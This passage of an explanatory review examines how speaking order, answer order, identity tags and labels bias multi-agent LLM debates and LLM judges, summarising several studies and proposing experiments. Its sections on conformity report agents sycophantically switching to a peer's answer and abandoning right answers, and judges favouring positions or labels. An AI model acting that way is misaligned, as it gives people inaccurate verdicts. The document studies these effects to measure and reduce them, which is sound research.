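| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |

On the question about the key, a less agreeable strong agent kept its answer and criticised the others' reasoning, and both weak agents changed their answers in the second round.

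The team was not always more accurate when the strong agent had more influence. When only the strong agent was prompted to be less agreeable, its influence was 68.4 per cent and the team's accuracy was 68.1 per cent. When the weak agents were also prompted to be highly agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose to 71.4 per cent but the team's accuracy fell to 67.2 per cent.

This can happen because the weak agents are sometimes right when the strong one is wrong. Suppose the two sides disagree on 100 questions. The strong agent is right on 50, the weak agents on 20, and neither on 30. A team that always follows the strong agent gets 50 right. A team that follows it on only 70 questions, and follows the weak agents on the other 30, can get 60 right if it keeps 45 of the strong agent's correct answers and 15 of the weak agents'. Accuracy therefore depends on which disagreements an agent wins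 as well as how many. If a weak agent yields too easily, the team loses some of these correct answers.

Xu and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that teams beat the strong model alone, which scored 62.3 per cent. But the teams also had four rounds to reconsider, while the single model had one attempt. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, controlled for this in debates among ten copies of small models. Copies that revised their own answers without seeing the others' did at least as well as the debaters.

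The personality prompt is also a modest remedy. Moving the strong agent to first place, with no prompt, gave slightly higher accuracy (68.8 per cent) than keeping it last and prompting it to be less agreeable. A simpler prompt that only named the trait, tested on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, shifted influence in the expected directions. But when it was used to make the strong agent less agreeable, accuracy was 74.2 per cent, about the same as the pair's average of 74.4 per cent without a prompt. Much of the fuller prompt's benefit may therefore come from its explicit instruction to resist changing an answer.

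### How long an early advantage lasts

An early advantage can also fade. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debate four political topics in all six speaking orders. The agents made opening statements, argued for ten rounds and made closing statements. A separate model rated each statement on a seven-point scale of agreement.

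Speaking order significantly affected the average ratings for abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes were usually about the same regardless of who had started.

The early advantage lasted until the final vote in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, perhaps because those agents were looking for a correct answer and had no reason to defend their first answer. The political agents had identities to maintain, which may have worked like a low-agreeableness prompt. The two studies also differ in length and in what they measure, so this explanation is speculative.

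In their main experiments, Bandaru and colleagues always had the neutral agent speak first, the Republican second and the Democrat third. This order keeps a partisan from opening the debate, but it does not balance the two partisans, because the Democrat always replies to the Republican in the same round.

### Why the last answer wins in one study and the first speaker in the other

Xu and colleagues point out that their manipulation differs from that of Zhang and colleagues. Reordering speakers changes the content agents read, whereas reordering finished answers changes only which one an agent reads last.

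A simple model shows how one habit could produce both results. This is an inference, and neither study tested it. Suppose each of the three copies that would answer X, Y and Z alone adopts the last answer it has read 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise gives its own. With simultaneous turns, each copy reads its two peers' answers in alphabetical order. With sequential turns, the copies speak in that order. After one round, each answer has a majority this often:

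| Majority answer | Simultaneous turns | Sequential turns |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 70% |
| Y | 21% | 21% |
| Z | 62% | 0% |
| None | 17% | 9% |

With simultaneous turns, two of the three copies read Z last. With sequential turns, the second copy reads only X, the first speaker's answer. If it adopts X, the third copy also reads X last. No copy speaks after the third, so Z cannot spread before the vote. A preference for the most recent answer can therefore favor the first speaker.

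Real debates last longer and have other influences. When the strong agent speaks last, it usually faces two messages in favour of one answer, and it may respond to their number more than to their order. Wrong majorities are also hard to overturn. In the logic puzzles used in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that started in a wrong majority ended with the right answer 34.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent for a smaller version of the model. Wu and colleagues also report that "debate order" had no significant effect, but they mean the order in which agents discussed the puzzle's characters, so the result does not bear on speaking order.

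### Testing seats among equal copies

Neither main comparison isolates the effect of an agent's position among equal agents. Zhang and colleagues arranged answers by whether they were correct, and Xu and colleagues set one strong agent against two weak ones. Swapping Xu's two sides would not isolate the effect of role, because the sides differ in size as well as ability.

In *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026), two agents argued for and against a proposal until one convinced the other. The agent that spoke first won 68 per cent of debates with Llama 3.1 405B, 66 per cent with GPT-OSS 120B and 60 per cent with Mistral 24B, averaged over first speakers on each side. Speaking first helped both the agent arguing for the proposal and the agent arguing against it, so the proposal itself does not explain the advantage. However, the agents had different personas, and in some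 debates one of them was deliberately abusive.

Speaking later can be an advantage when a task rewards knowing what others want. Kikuta (2026), in *AI Tour Meeting*, had three Qwen3.5-9B agents plan a day trip and ran each meeting three times so that every agent took a turn speaking first, second and third. When the agents' preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first. When their preferences were aligned, speaking order made no significant difference. Later speakers had heard more about what would satisfy the others, while the first speaker usually had to ask before it could make an acceptable proposal.

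The effect of speaking order also depends on which outcome is measured. In *CalBench* (2026), agents negotiated meeting times while trying to keep details of their calendars private. First speakers lost about a quarter more privacy than later ones, but speaking first had little effect on how good the resulting schedule was for them.

A trial with equal copies could combine rotation with independent first answers.

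1. Ask three copies of one model each question alone, and keep the questions on which they give three different answers. No answer then starts with a majority.
2. Give each copy its own answer as a private note, and run a sequential debate in all six speaking orders. Each answer then takes each seat twice.
3. In a separate condition, show all the copies the same three finished answers, in each of the six orders, and let them revise simultaneously.
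4. Repeat some debates unchanged to estimate the noise floor.

The outcome is how often the group adopts the answer that started in each seat. Running all six orders puts each answer in each seat equally often, so a preference for an answer's content doesn't favor any seat. With 300 questions as the units of analysis, the standard error of each seat's share of adopted answers is below 3 percentage points.

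The experimenter could also show a fresh copy of the model finished transcripts from the sequential debates, with the messages in reverse order. If the first speaker's answer still wins, its advantage comes mainly from what the later speakers wrote. If the verdict changes, the order of the messages also matters. The reversed transcripts would need some care, since a reply makes less sense when it comes before the message it answers.

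### Removing, exploiting or offsetting the bias

When agents first answer independently, the first speaker can't shape everyone else's starting point. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), each agent answers privately, joins a group discussion with its own answer in its prompt, and then answers privately again. The discussion still has a speaking order, however. If the program instead shows everyone the finished answers, the answer listed last can regain its advantage. Only a vote without any exchange between agents removes the effects of both speaking order and reading order.

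Rotating the order balances the advantage across many debates but, like a shared shuffle, doesn't remove it from any single debate. Running the same debate in several orders and combining the verdicts would also weaken the advantage within each debate, but would take more computation.

| Remedy | What it does to the bias | Do the agents remain interchangeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent first answers | Removes the first speaker's effect on others' starting answers, but not the effect of reading order | Yes |
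| Vote without debate | Removes both order effects | Yes |
| Rotated order | Balances the advantage across debates without removing it from any one | Yes, on average |
| Ordering by agreement | Exploits the advantage of the last place to strengthen the majority | Yes, since an agent's place depends only on its answer |
| Strong agent first | Exploits the advantage of speaking first | No |
| Less agreeable strong agent | Offsets the disadvantage of speaking last | No |

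The last two remedies require knowing which agent is stronger, so they do not apply to copies of one model. Giving every copy the same low-agreeableness prompt would preserve the symmetry and might slow a cascade, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. Agents that speak in turn still cannot all read identical text, because each later speaker has a longer transcript in its prompt. An experiment that needs identical prompts therefore has to use simultaneous turns and show every agent the same list, which brings back a shared bias towards whichever answer comes last.

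## What happens when agents can tell their own answers from others'

Showing every agent the same list of answers also requires removing identity tags. A prompt that introduces one answer as "your most recent opinion" marks a different answer for each agent, so no two agents read the same text. Tags can also lead an agent to accept an answer because a peer gave it, or to keep one because the prompt calls it the agent's own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) calls these tendencies sycophancy and self-bias, and combines them in one measure.

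### Conformity, obstinacy and the identity bias coefficient

The measure uses only cases in which an agent and its peer gave different answers in the previous round. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent switches to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. They can add up to less than 1, because an agent sometimes moves to a third answer. The gap between them is

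Δ = conformity − obstinacy.

A positive gap is not enough to show deference. The agent may have thought its peer's answer the likelier one all along, and given its own by a chance draw. Choi and colleagues separate these explanations with a model of how beliefs change. Each agent has a count for every possible answer, and it gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After reading, the agent adds a weight w_self to the count of its own earlier answer and a weight w_peer to the count of its peer's. If α_own and α_peer are the counts before reading and S is the total after it, then

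conformity = (α_peer + w_peer) / S,

obstinacy = (α_own + w_self) / S,

Δ = (α_peer − α_own) / S + (w_peer − w_self) / S.

The term with the counts is the belief difference, and the term with the weights is the identity bias. Suppose an agent starts with counts of 5 for its own answer, 3 for its peer's and 2 for everything else. With tags, it gives its own answer a weight of 1 and its peer's a weight of 3. Without tags, it can't tell which answer is its own, so it gives each a weight of 2.

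| | Own answer | Peer's answer | Other answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 5 | 3 | 2 | |
| After reading, with tags | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| After reading, without tags | 7 | 5 | 2 | −0.14 |

With tags, the agent is as likely to switch as to stay only because the extra weight it gives its peer's answer offsets its initial preference for its own. The identity bias coefficient measures this extra weight by subtracting the gap without tags from the gap with them. Here it is 0 − (−0.14) = 0.14, which equals the identity bias term, (3 − 1)/14. A positive coefficient indicates sycophancy, and a negative one indicates self-bias.

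The subtraction removes the belief difference only if the total weight is the same in both conditions, as it is here (1 + 3 = 2 + 2). If each untagged answer had a weight of 1, S would be 12 instead of 14. The gap without tags would then be −0.17 and the coefficient would be 0.17, even though the agent treated the tagged answers the same way.

This assumption matters less for copies of one model, because their belief differences cancel on average. Two copies with the same beliefs are equally likely to disagree the other way round, with the agent giving the answer with a count of 3 and its peer giving the answer with a count of 5. The tagged gap is then (8 − 4)/14 = 0.29. The average of 0 and 0.29 is 0.14, so the average tagged gap measures the identity bias by itself.

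Without tags, the average gap should be zero for copies, even if the belief model is wrong. Both answers come from the same model, the agent has no memory of writing either, and a prompt that lists them in random order gives it no way to tell which one is its own.

### Five models on four benchmarks

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of the same model, in which each copy read one peer's answer. They tested five models, all small by current standards, on 198 to 300 questions from each of four benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), the professional medicine part of MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows the gap after one round of debate, with and without tags.

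| Model | GPQA | Medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

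The coefficient is positive in 18 of the 20 cases. The exceptions are Mistral-7B on medicine and GSM8K. The effect is largest for Qwen-32B on medical questions, where the model, when it disagreed with its peer, switched to the peer's answer 80 per cent of the time with tags and 51 per cent without them.

The coefficient also depends on the design of the debate. It was higher in a second round than in the first. On medical questions, it fell from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen-32B when the agents had different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer. It also fell on every benchmark when Qwen-7B agents faced four disagreeing peers instead of one, although the paper's main text suggests that bias can build up with more peers.

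### Right answers abandoned and wrong answers corrected

Deference does harm when an agent gives up a right answer. Choi and colleagues measure this as subversion, the rate at which an agent with the right answer gives a wrong one after reading a peer's wrong answer. They also measure correction, the rate at which an agent with a wrong answer gives the right one after reading a peer's right answer. For Qwen-32B on medical questions, removing the tags cut subversion by 64.3 per cent and correction by only 14.9 per cent. Subversion also fell by a larger percentage than correction in most other cases.

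Comparing percentage reductions makes the benefit of removing the tags look larger than it is. In the belief model, removing them lowers the correction and subversion rates by the same number of percentage points. The subversion rate is usually lower, because right answers tend to start with more belief, so the same drop is a larger percentage of it. Suppose the right answer has a count of 5 and the wrong one 3, with the weights from the earlier example. Correction then falls from 8/14 to 7/14, or by 12.5 per cent, and subversion falls from 6/14 to 5/14, or by 16.7 per cent.

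This cannot be the whole explanation for Qwen-32B's result. The model adopts its peer's answer in 80 per cent of disagreements, so it must often abandon right answers. Cutting its subversion by 64.3 per cent is therefore a large reduction in percentage points too.

Even so, accuracy stayed about the same for the three models compared. One likely reason is that the agents seldom disagreed. Qwen-32B's conformity and obstinacy rates on medical questions are all multiples of 1/125, which suggests about 125 disagreements among 1,360 answers. The belief model doesn't predict an improvement either. Each answer a copy reads is drawn from beliefs that all the copies share, so reading it doesn't change those beliefs on average.

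Losing right answers in a debate is also, by itself, weak evidence of identity bias. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right. Pairs of Llama 3.3 70B agents failed to agree on the right answer in 86 per cent of such debates on a commonsense test, and in 62 per cent on a harder knowledge test. If two agents each chose at random between one right and one wrong answer, regardless of who gave it, they would fail 75 per cent of the time.

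### Gaps that should have been zero

Several of the gaps without tags are well away from zero, which the symmetry between copies does not allow except by chance. If n disagreements are independent, the standard error of a gap is

√((conformity + obstinacy − Δ²) / n).

Chance can explain some of these gaps. Qwen-32B's rates on GSM8K are all multiples of 1/55, so they may come from as few as 55 disagreements. The standard error would then be 0.13, more than twice the size of the −0.054 gap.

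Mistral-7B's gap of −0.157 on GSM8K is harder to attribute to chance. It would be more than two standard errors from zero if the model had more than about 120 disagreements, and the design allowed up to 1,500. If chance is not the cause, something other than the tags must have shown the agents which answer was their own, such as an earlier turn left in the conversation. The published prompt template contains no such cue.

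These gaps also distort the coefficient. About half of Llama-8B's coefficient of 0.307 on medical questions comes from the untagged gap of −0.157. If that gap is an error, 0.151 is the better estimate of the bias. The overall finding doesn't depend on this choice, since 18 of the 20 tagged gaps are positive too.

### What else changed with the tags

A more serious problem is that the tagged and anonymised prompts differ in answer order as well as in tags. The tagged prompt always puts the agent's own answer first and its peer's answer last. The anonymised prompt calls them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and puts them in random order. The agent therefore can't use position to identify its own answer in the anonymised prompt, but the comparison can't separate the effect of removing the tags from the effect of changing the order.

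Suppose an agent ignores tags and, 70 per cent of the time, adopts the answer it reads last. Otherwise it adopts the other answer. With tags, its conformity is 0.7 and its obstinacy 0.3. Without tags, both are 0.5. The agent has no identity bias, yet its coefficient is 0.4, higher than 17 of the 20 that Choi and colleagues found. Reading order can have an effect this large in debates.

The closing instruction also differs in meaning between the two prompts. Both ask the agent to consider "these agents' opinions". In the tagged prompt, that phrase most naturally refers only to the peer's answer, because that answer comes just before it under the heading of other agents' opinions. In the anonymised prompt, it covers both answers. An agent that follows the instruction would therefore give its peer's answer more weight when the tags are present.

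*Who Convinced Whom?* separates the effect of labelling a text as the agent's own from the effect of its position. The study swapped the text in the agent's own slot with the text in a peer's slot, leaving the wording unchanged, and placed the agent's own slot both before and after the peers' slots. Labelling a text as the agent's own multiplied the odds that the agent chose that text's answer over the rival one by about 2.1 in Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 in Gemma-4-E4B. Moving the slot changed the odds by at most 3 per cent.

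This is self-bias, the opposite of what Choi and colleagues found, even though both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. The difference may come from how they measured the agents' choices. *Who Convinced Whom?* measured the model's preference as soon as it had seen the messages, while Choi and colleagues scored the answer the model wrote after reasoning. The setups also differed, since *Who Convinced Whom?* included moral dilemmas and harmful requests and gave each agent two peers instead of one. The very small position effect is evidence that reading order doesn't explain Choi and colleagues' results, unless order matters more once the agent reasons.

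A direct test of whether agents defer to peers because they are peers would run full debates with eight prompts, varying whether the answers are tagged, whether the agent's own answer comes first or last, and whether the agent is told to consider the peer's answer or both answers. Until someone runs this test, a positive coefficient shows only that agents respond to the tagged prompt as a whole.

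Whether agents favor their own answers or others', removing the tags helps keep them interchangeable, because two copies that read each other's answers in the same order then have identical prompts.

### Recognition without tags

When all the agents are copies of one model, an agent can't recognise its own answer by style, because the others write in the same style. In a group of different models, an agent could recognise its answer by style even without a tag showing who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about the next word in text written by each of the five. Every model was least uncertain on its own text. In a comparison across sizes, this effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

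Models are much worse at identifying their own writing when asked to. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below a 90 per cent baseline when asked whether a text was theirs, and did little better than chance at identifying which of ten models had written it.

Other results are mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two earlier findings. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to recognise their own outputs, and that this ability was accompanied by a preference for them. Davidson and colleagues found that models did not consistently recognise their own outputs and instead picked the answer that seemed best.

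A model might still favour familiar text even if it cannot identify who wrote it. To check for this in a mixed group, an experimenter could have a separate model rewrite all the answers in one style and see whether the gap between conformity and obstinacy changes.

Agents can also see model names in more than one place. In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) studied a system in which three agents score political statements, read one another's scores and revise their own. Hiding model names in their messages barely changed how far the agents moved towards their peers (the coefficient was between −0.018 and 0.003 on a scoring scale from −2 to 2). But the agents could still see a fact-checking model's name in another part of the prompt.

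Dietrich reports that a bias appeared once both sources of names were hidden. Visible names made agents that all ran on the same model move further towards their peers, and had the opposite effect in a mixed team. Dietrich attributes the earlier near-zero result to opposite effects that cancelled out. However, the comparison behind that result changed only the names in the agents' messages, so the simpler explanation is that those names had little effect by themselves.

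### When one agent knows more

When agents are copies with the same information, knowing which one gave an answer doesn't help in judging whether it is right, so removing the tags loses nothing useful. In a mixed group, removing them may hide which agent is the expert. Choi and colleagues tested for this loss by giving one Qwen-7B agent a doctor persona and another a general assistant persona. On medical questions, removing the tags lowered conformity to the doctor from 52 to 35 per cent and conformity to the assistant from 64 to 43 per cent, a drop of about a third in each case.

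That result is weak evidence that experts keep their influence. The doctor was no more accurate than the assistant when each worked alone, so there was no real expert to follow. The published rates also match a drop from 12 to 8 cases out of 23 for the doctor, and from 9 to 6 out of 14 for the assistant. If those are the actual counts, the identical drops come from only seven answers in total.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied teams with real differences in knowledge. Four agents discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a different team for each benchmark. Even when the prompt named the agent with the most expertise on a problem, the teams did 6.3 to 41.1 per cent worse than their best member, depending on the benchmark.

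Researchers gave one agent all the knowledge relevant to a task about surviving at sea. Telling the team which agent was the expert helped only modestly, and the agents tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views instead of deferring to the expert. Anonymising such a team would therefore do little harm to its performance, but mainly because the team makes poor use of knowing who the expert is.

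Agents do respond to some descriptions of a source. *Who Convinced Whom?* introduced a peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by about 1.8 in Qwen, 2.4 in Llama and 6.7 in Gemma. Changing the peer's status multiplied the odds by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description at all.

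A designer could therefore remove the tags that mark answers as "yours" or "another agent's" and instead show each answer with the measured track record of the agent that gave it. For copies of one model, the records would differ only by chance, so showing them would give the agents a misleading reason to treat one another differently.

### Group labels and past behaviour

A tag can also mark an agent's group. If agents that share a label favour one another, the label itself may be the cause, or they may be responding to how members of each group have behaved. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) separated these explanations using societies of eight agents in two groups, with arbitrary group names that changed from one society to the next.

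The agents played ten rounds in which each divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave each agent a series of separate decisions, with or without the group labels and with or without the record of earlier rounds. Favouritism is the number of points the agent gave its own group minus the number it gave the other.

- The label effect is favouritism with labels but no history, minus favouritism with neither.
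- The history effect is favouritism with both labels and history, minus favouritism with labels alone.

When GPT-4.1 mini lost nothing by giving points away, the label effect was 6.2 points and the history effect was 0.4. When it could keep points for itself, the label effect fell to 1.8 and the history effect rose to 3.8. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. An experiment with only the first condition and no history would have greatly overstated the effect of the label.

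Hiding the labels did not always remove the favouritism, because the agents still recognised individual names from the record, not because they had a lasting bias towards the group. When Chen replaced those names as well, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

Chen also replaced the real histories with scripted ones. The table shows favouritism for four of the 18 models when the agents could keep points and the labels were hidden.

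| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6 | 0.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

The models mostly copied the behaviour in the record, even when that meant favouring the other group. Claude Opus 5.5 was a partial exception because it copied generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own. In the weaker models, the size of the record's effect depended on the prompt's wording, and rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect in GPT-4.1 mini.

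GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when the agents created their own history, and its label effect was zero. It looked unbiased because its copies had all started with even splits and then kept to the pattern they saw. When the history was scripted to show favouritism, it favoured its own group by more than five points.

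## How a judge's verdict depends on side and label

In some debates, a judge that took no part gives the verdict. The judge reads one prompt containing the speeches in order, each under the name of the side that gave it, followed by an instruction to answer with one of two labels. Even when the arguments stay the same, the verdict can depend on which side speaks first, which speaks last, what the sides are called, and the order in which the instruction lists the possible answers.

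If the sides alternate and give the same number of speeches, the side that speaks first never speaks last. A judge's preference for the first speaker then looks the same as a prejudice against the last one. Designers also usually call the first speaker "A", which makes it hard to separate a preference for that label from a preference for the position.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as debate judges

In a 2024 study of models that are now outdated, Liu and colleagues varied these features across about 1,300 debates from the website debate.org. They balanced the sample so that the side with the last word had won the audience vote in half the debates.

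Both models favoured the answer listed second in the instruction. With the labels A and B, when the side against the motion was listed second in every prompt instead of in half of them, 54 of GPT-4's verdicts moved towards that side and 6 moved away from it.

The researchers also swapped the two sides' labels. The table counts the debates in which the same label won before and after the swap, which means the winning side changed.

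| Labels | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B 178, A 59 | B 36, A 4 |
| P and C | P 166, C 99 | C 134, P 6 |
| 1 and −1 | −1 556, 1 33 | −1 166, 1 11 |
| Pro and Con | Con 298, Pro 147 | Con 581, Pro 6 |

A judge without label bias would produce roughly equal counts within each cell. The last row needs caution, because labelling the side that argues for the motion "Con" contradicts that side's speeches. GPT-3.5 showed little preference between M and N, which are adjacent in the alphabet but rarely used as a pair of labels.

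When the sides were labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the closing side as the winner in 64 per cent of debates and GPT-4 in 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the audience. Asking GPT-3.5 to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict seemed to help, but a small pilot suggested that this added a bias towards the side for the motion, which happened to offset the model's preference for the second answer.

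### Judging both arrangements

The standard remedy has four steps.

1. Show the judge the two sides, with X as "A" in first place and Y as "B" in second, and record the verdict.
2. Show a fresh copy of the judge the same material with the places and labels exchanged.
3. Translate both verdicts back from labels to sides.
4. If both name the same side, that side wins. If they differ, record a tie, or average the judge's probabilities and pick the side above one half.

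*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses the strict version with GPT-5.1 as the judge, and counts a win only when both orders agree.

Averaging probabilities works if the advantage of a place is the same for both sides. Let c be the judge's preference for X's content, in log-odds, and b the combined advantage of being called A and coming first. The judge's log-odds for X are then c + b when X is called A and comes first, and c − b when X is called B and comes second. The average of the two probabilities exceeds one half exactly when c is positive. With c = 0.5 and b = 2, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.18, which average 0.55, so X wins narrowly, while the strict rule records a tie. Because the label and the place change together, two readings are enough to cancel both biases, but only a crossed design can separate them.

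A second reading in the other order doubles the cost. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, a thousand judgments of short answers cost $7.28 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $0.04 with Jev, one of the typed decision models that return only probabilities. Debate transcripts cost more to judge because they are longer. Averaging the results from the two orders changed the typed models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

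The gain is small because, if a tie counts as half a correct answer, the accuracy of the strict rule equals the average of the accuracies in the two orders. The rule stops either side from benefiting from its position and flags the cases where position decided the verdict, but it adds no information about which side is right.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, gave four small open-weight judges 534 pairs of answers in which the better answer was known. Depending on the judge, 31 to 50 per cent of verdicts reversed when the answers were swapped, so the strict rule would leave up to half the comparisons undecided. On the pairs that reversed, the first verdict was right 47 to 51 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss. On the stable pairs it was right 60 to 69 per cent of the time, so a verdict that survives the swap is still often wrong. Repeating the same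 order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping changed 19 to 47, so chance did not cause the reversals.

Shaik and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict reversals from the judge's internal activations during the first reading. Given one pair whose verdict would reverse and one whose verdict would not, the classifier assigned the higher risk to the first between 62 and 85 per cent of the time. A designer might therefore run the second reading only when the predicted risk is high, though the researchers did not test how much this would save.

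Swapping the answers' positions also does not correct a bias caused by how an answer is written, because the wording moves with the answer. When Lukassen and colleagues had the better answer rewritten in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed model fell from 99 to 42 per cent.

Shortcuts that avoid the second reading are unreliable. Every prompt in that study told the judge to ignore the order of the answers, but the typed models still showed position bias. Correcting for a bias measured elsewhere could make the bias worse, because the same model can favor different positions in different studies. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini gave 329 order-biased pairs of verdicts, and in 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

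Order barely affected the text-writing judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested, so a second reading in the opposite order may change few verdicts for the best current judges. Those judges also showed no bias towards an answer when a famous model's name replaced its neutral label, though three of the typed models did. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins differed from one half. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Like any measure of overall lean, this one misses reversals that cancel out.

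### Swapping a transcript or rerunning the debate

An experimenter can freely swap the order of two independent answers, but swapping the speeches in a finished debate may put a rebuttal before the claim it rebuts. The experimenter can still swap the sides' names and the order of the answer options without changing the arguments.

The alternative to a transcript swap, which measures only how order affects the judge, is to rerun the debate with the other side speaking first. The rerun measures the total advantage of a speaking position, including any effect of order on the debaters.

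In *Debate-to-Detect*, Han, Zheng and Tang (2025) had GPT-4o agents argue over whether news stories were real, with other GPT-4o agents as judges. Reversing the speaking order changed 12 of 200 verdicts, and renaming "Affirmative" and "Negative" as "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed 9. In each changed verdict, the score moved by at most 5 points on a 35-point scale. A rerun of the experiment needs a stronger control for chance.

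Han and colleagues conclude that the system resists both biases. The 12 changed verdicts can shift either side's share of wins by at most 6 percentage points. But the researchers report no reruns with the original order and names, and the debaters wrote at a temperature of 0.7, so all the changes could be due to chance.

### Several judges together

A panel of copies of one judge does not remove a bias the copies share. Suppose two sides are equally good and each copy picks the first one 60 per cent of the time. If nine copies read the sides in the same order, a majority will pick the first one 73 per cent of the time. Giving each order to half the panel cancels this advantage, as independent shuffling does for players in a game. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated samples from one judge add little when their errors are correlated.

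Panels can also deliberate. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a judge scored two answers, read a critic's response and revised, for three rounds. For 480 pairs of answers, with a copy of the judge as the critic, the table shows how often the final verdict stayed the same when the two answers were swapped.

| Judge | Alone | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
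| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | 77.2% | 69.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |

The table shows that debate made verdicts less stable. This is weaker than Ma and colleagues' conclusion that debate amplifies position bias, because their measure does not subtract the verdict changes that would occur if the same debate ran twice. The prompt also encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which probably added noise. Stability also fell in their tests of other biases, such as a preference for longer answers, as it would if debate made every verdict noisier.

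Another of their experiments partly supports the claim. They used a critic that could not respond to the order of the answers, because a method called PINE had changed how it processes position. With this critic, 83.1 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts after three rounds stayed the same when the answers were swapped, compared with 64.8 per cent when the critic was a copy of GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary critics may therefore pass on their own position bias. But the PINE critic was also a different, older model, which may simply have been less persuasive.

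A meta-judge, a model that reads several judges' verdicts in shuffled order and either selects one or writes its own, did better. On a second set of 439 pairs, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict after the swap 79.3 per cent of the time when it judged alone and 85.4 per cent when it wrote a verdict after reading those of four judges. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 80.9 to 85.9 per cent, but Llama 3.3 70B did not improve. A meta-judge that read only two verdicts was generally less stable than a single judge.

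The judges' roles can matter more than their discussion. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of a model to be strict and another to be lenient. The two copies scored essays and summaries from 1 to 5, then exchanged scores and reasons for four rounds, and their final scores were averaged. The table shows the average scores for six models on 600 Korean essays, and the typical error against human scores.

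| Who scored the essays | Average score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | |
| One neutral judge | 3.35 | 0.64 |
| Two neutral judges in discussion | 3.25 | 0.73 |
| Strict and lenient judges in discussion | 2.90 | 0.94 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.97 |

The strict and lenient judges reached a consensus well below the midpoint of the scores that each role gave alone. The error also depended on which model had which role. It was 0.75 with Gemma 3 27B as the strict judge and Qwen3.5-9B as the lenient one, and 1.14 with the roles exchanged.

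Song and colleagues gave the roles different instructions, so their result is not label bias, and they did not test order. A test of label bias would give both judges the same neutral instructions and change only their names. The neutral pair is the safer design for a panel of interchangeable judges, although it was still less accurate than a single judge on the essays.

### A study of 369 human judges

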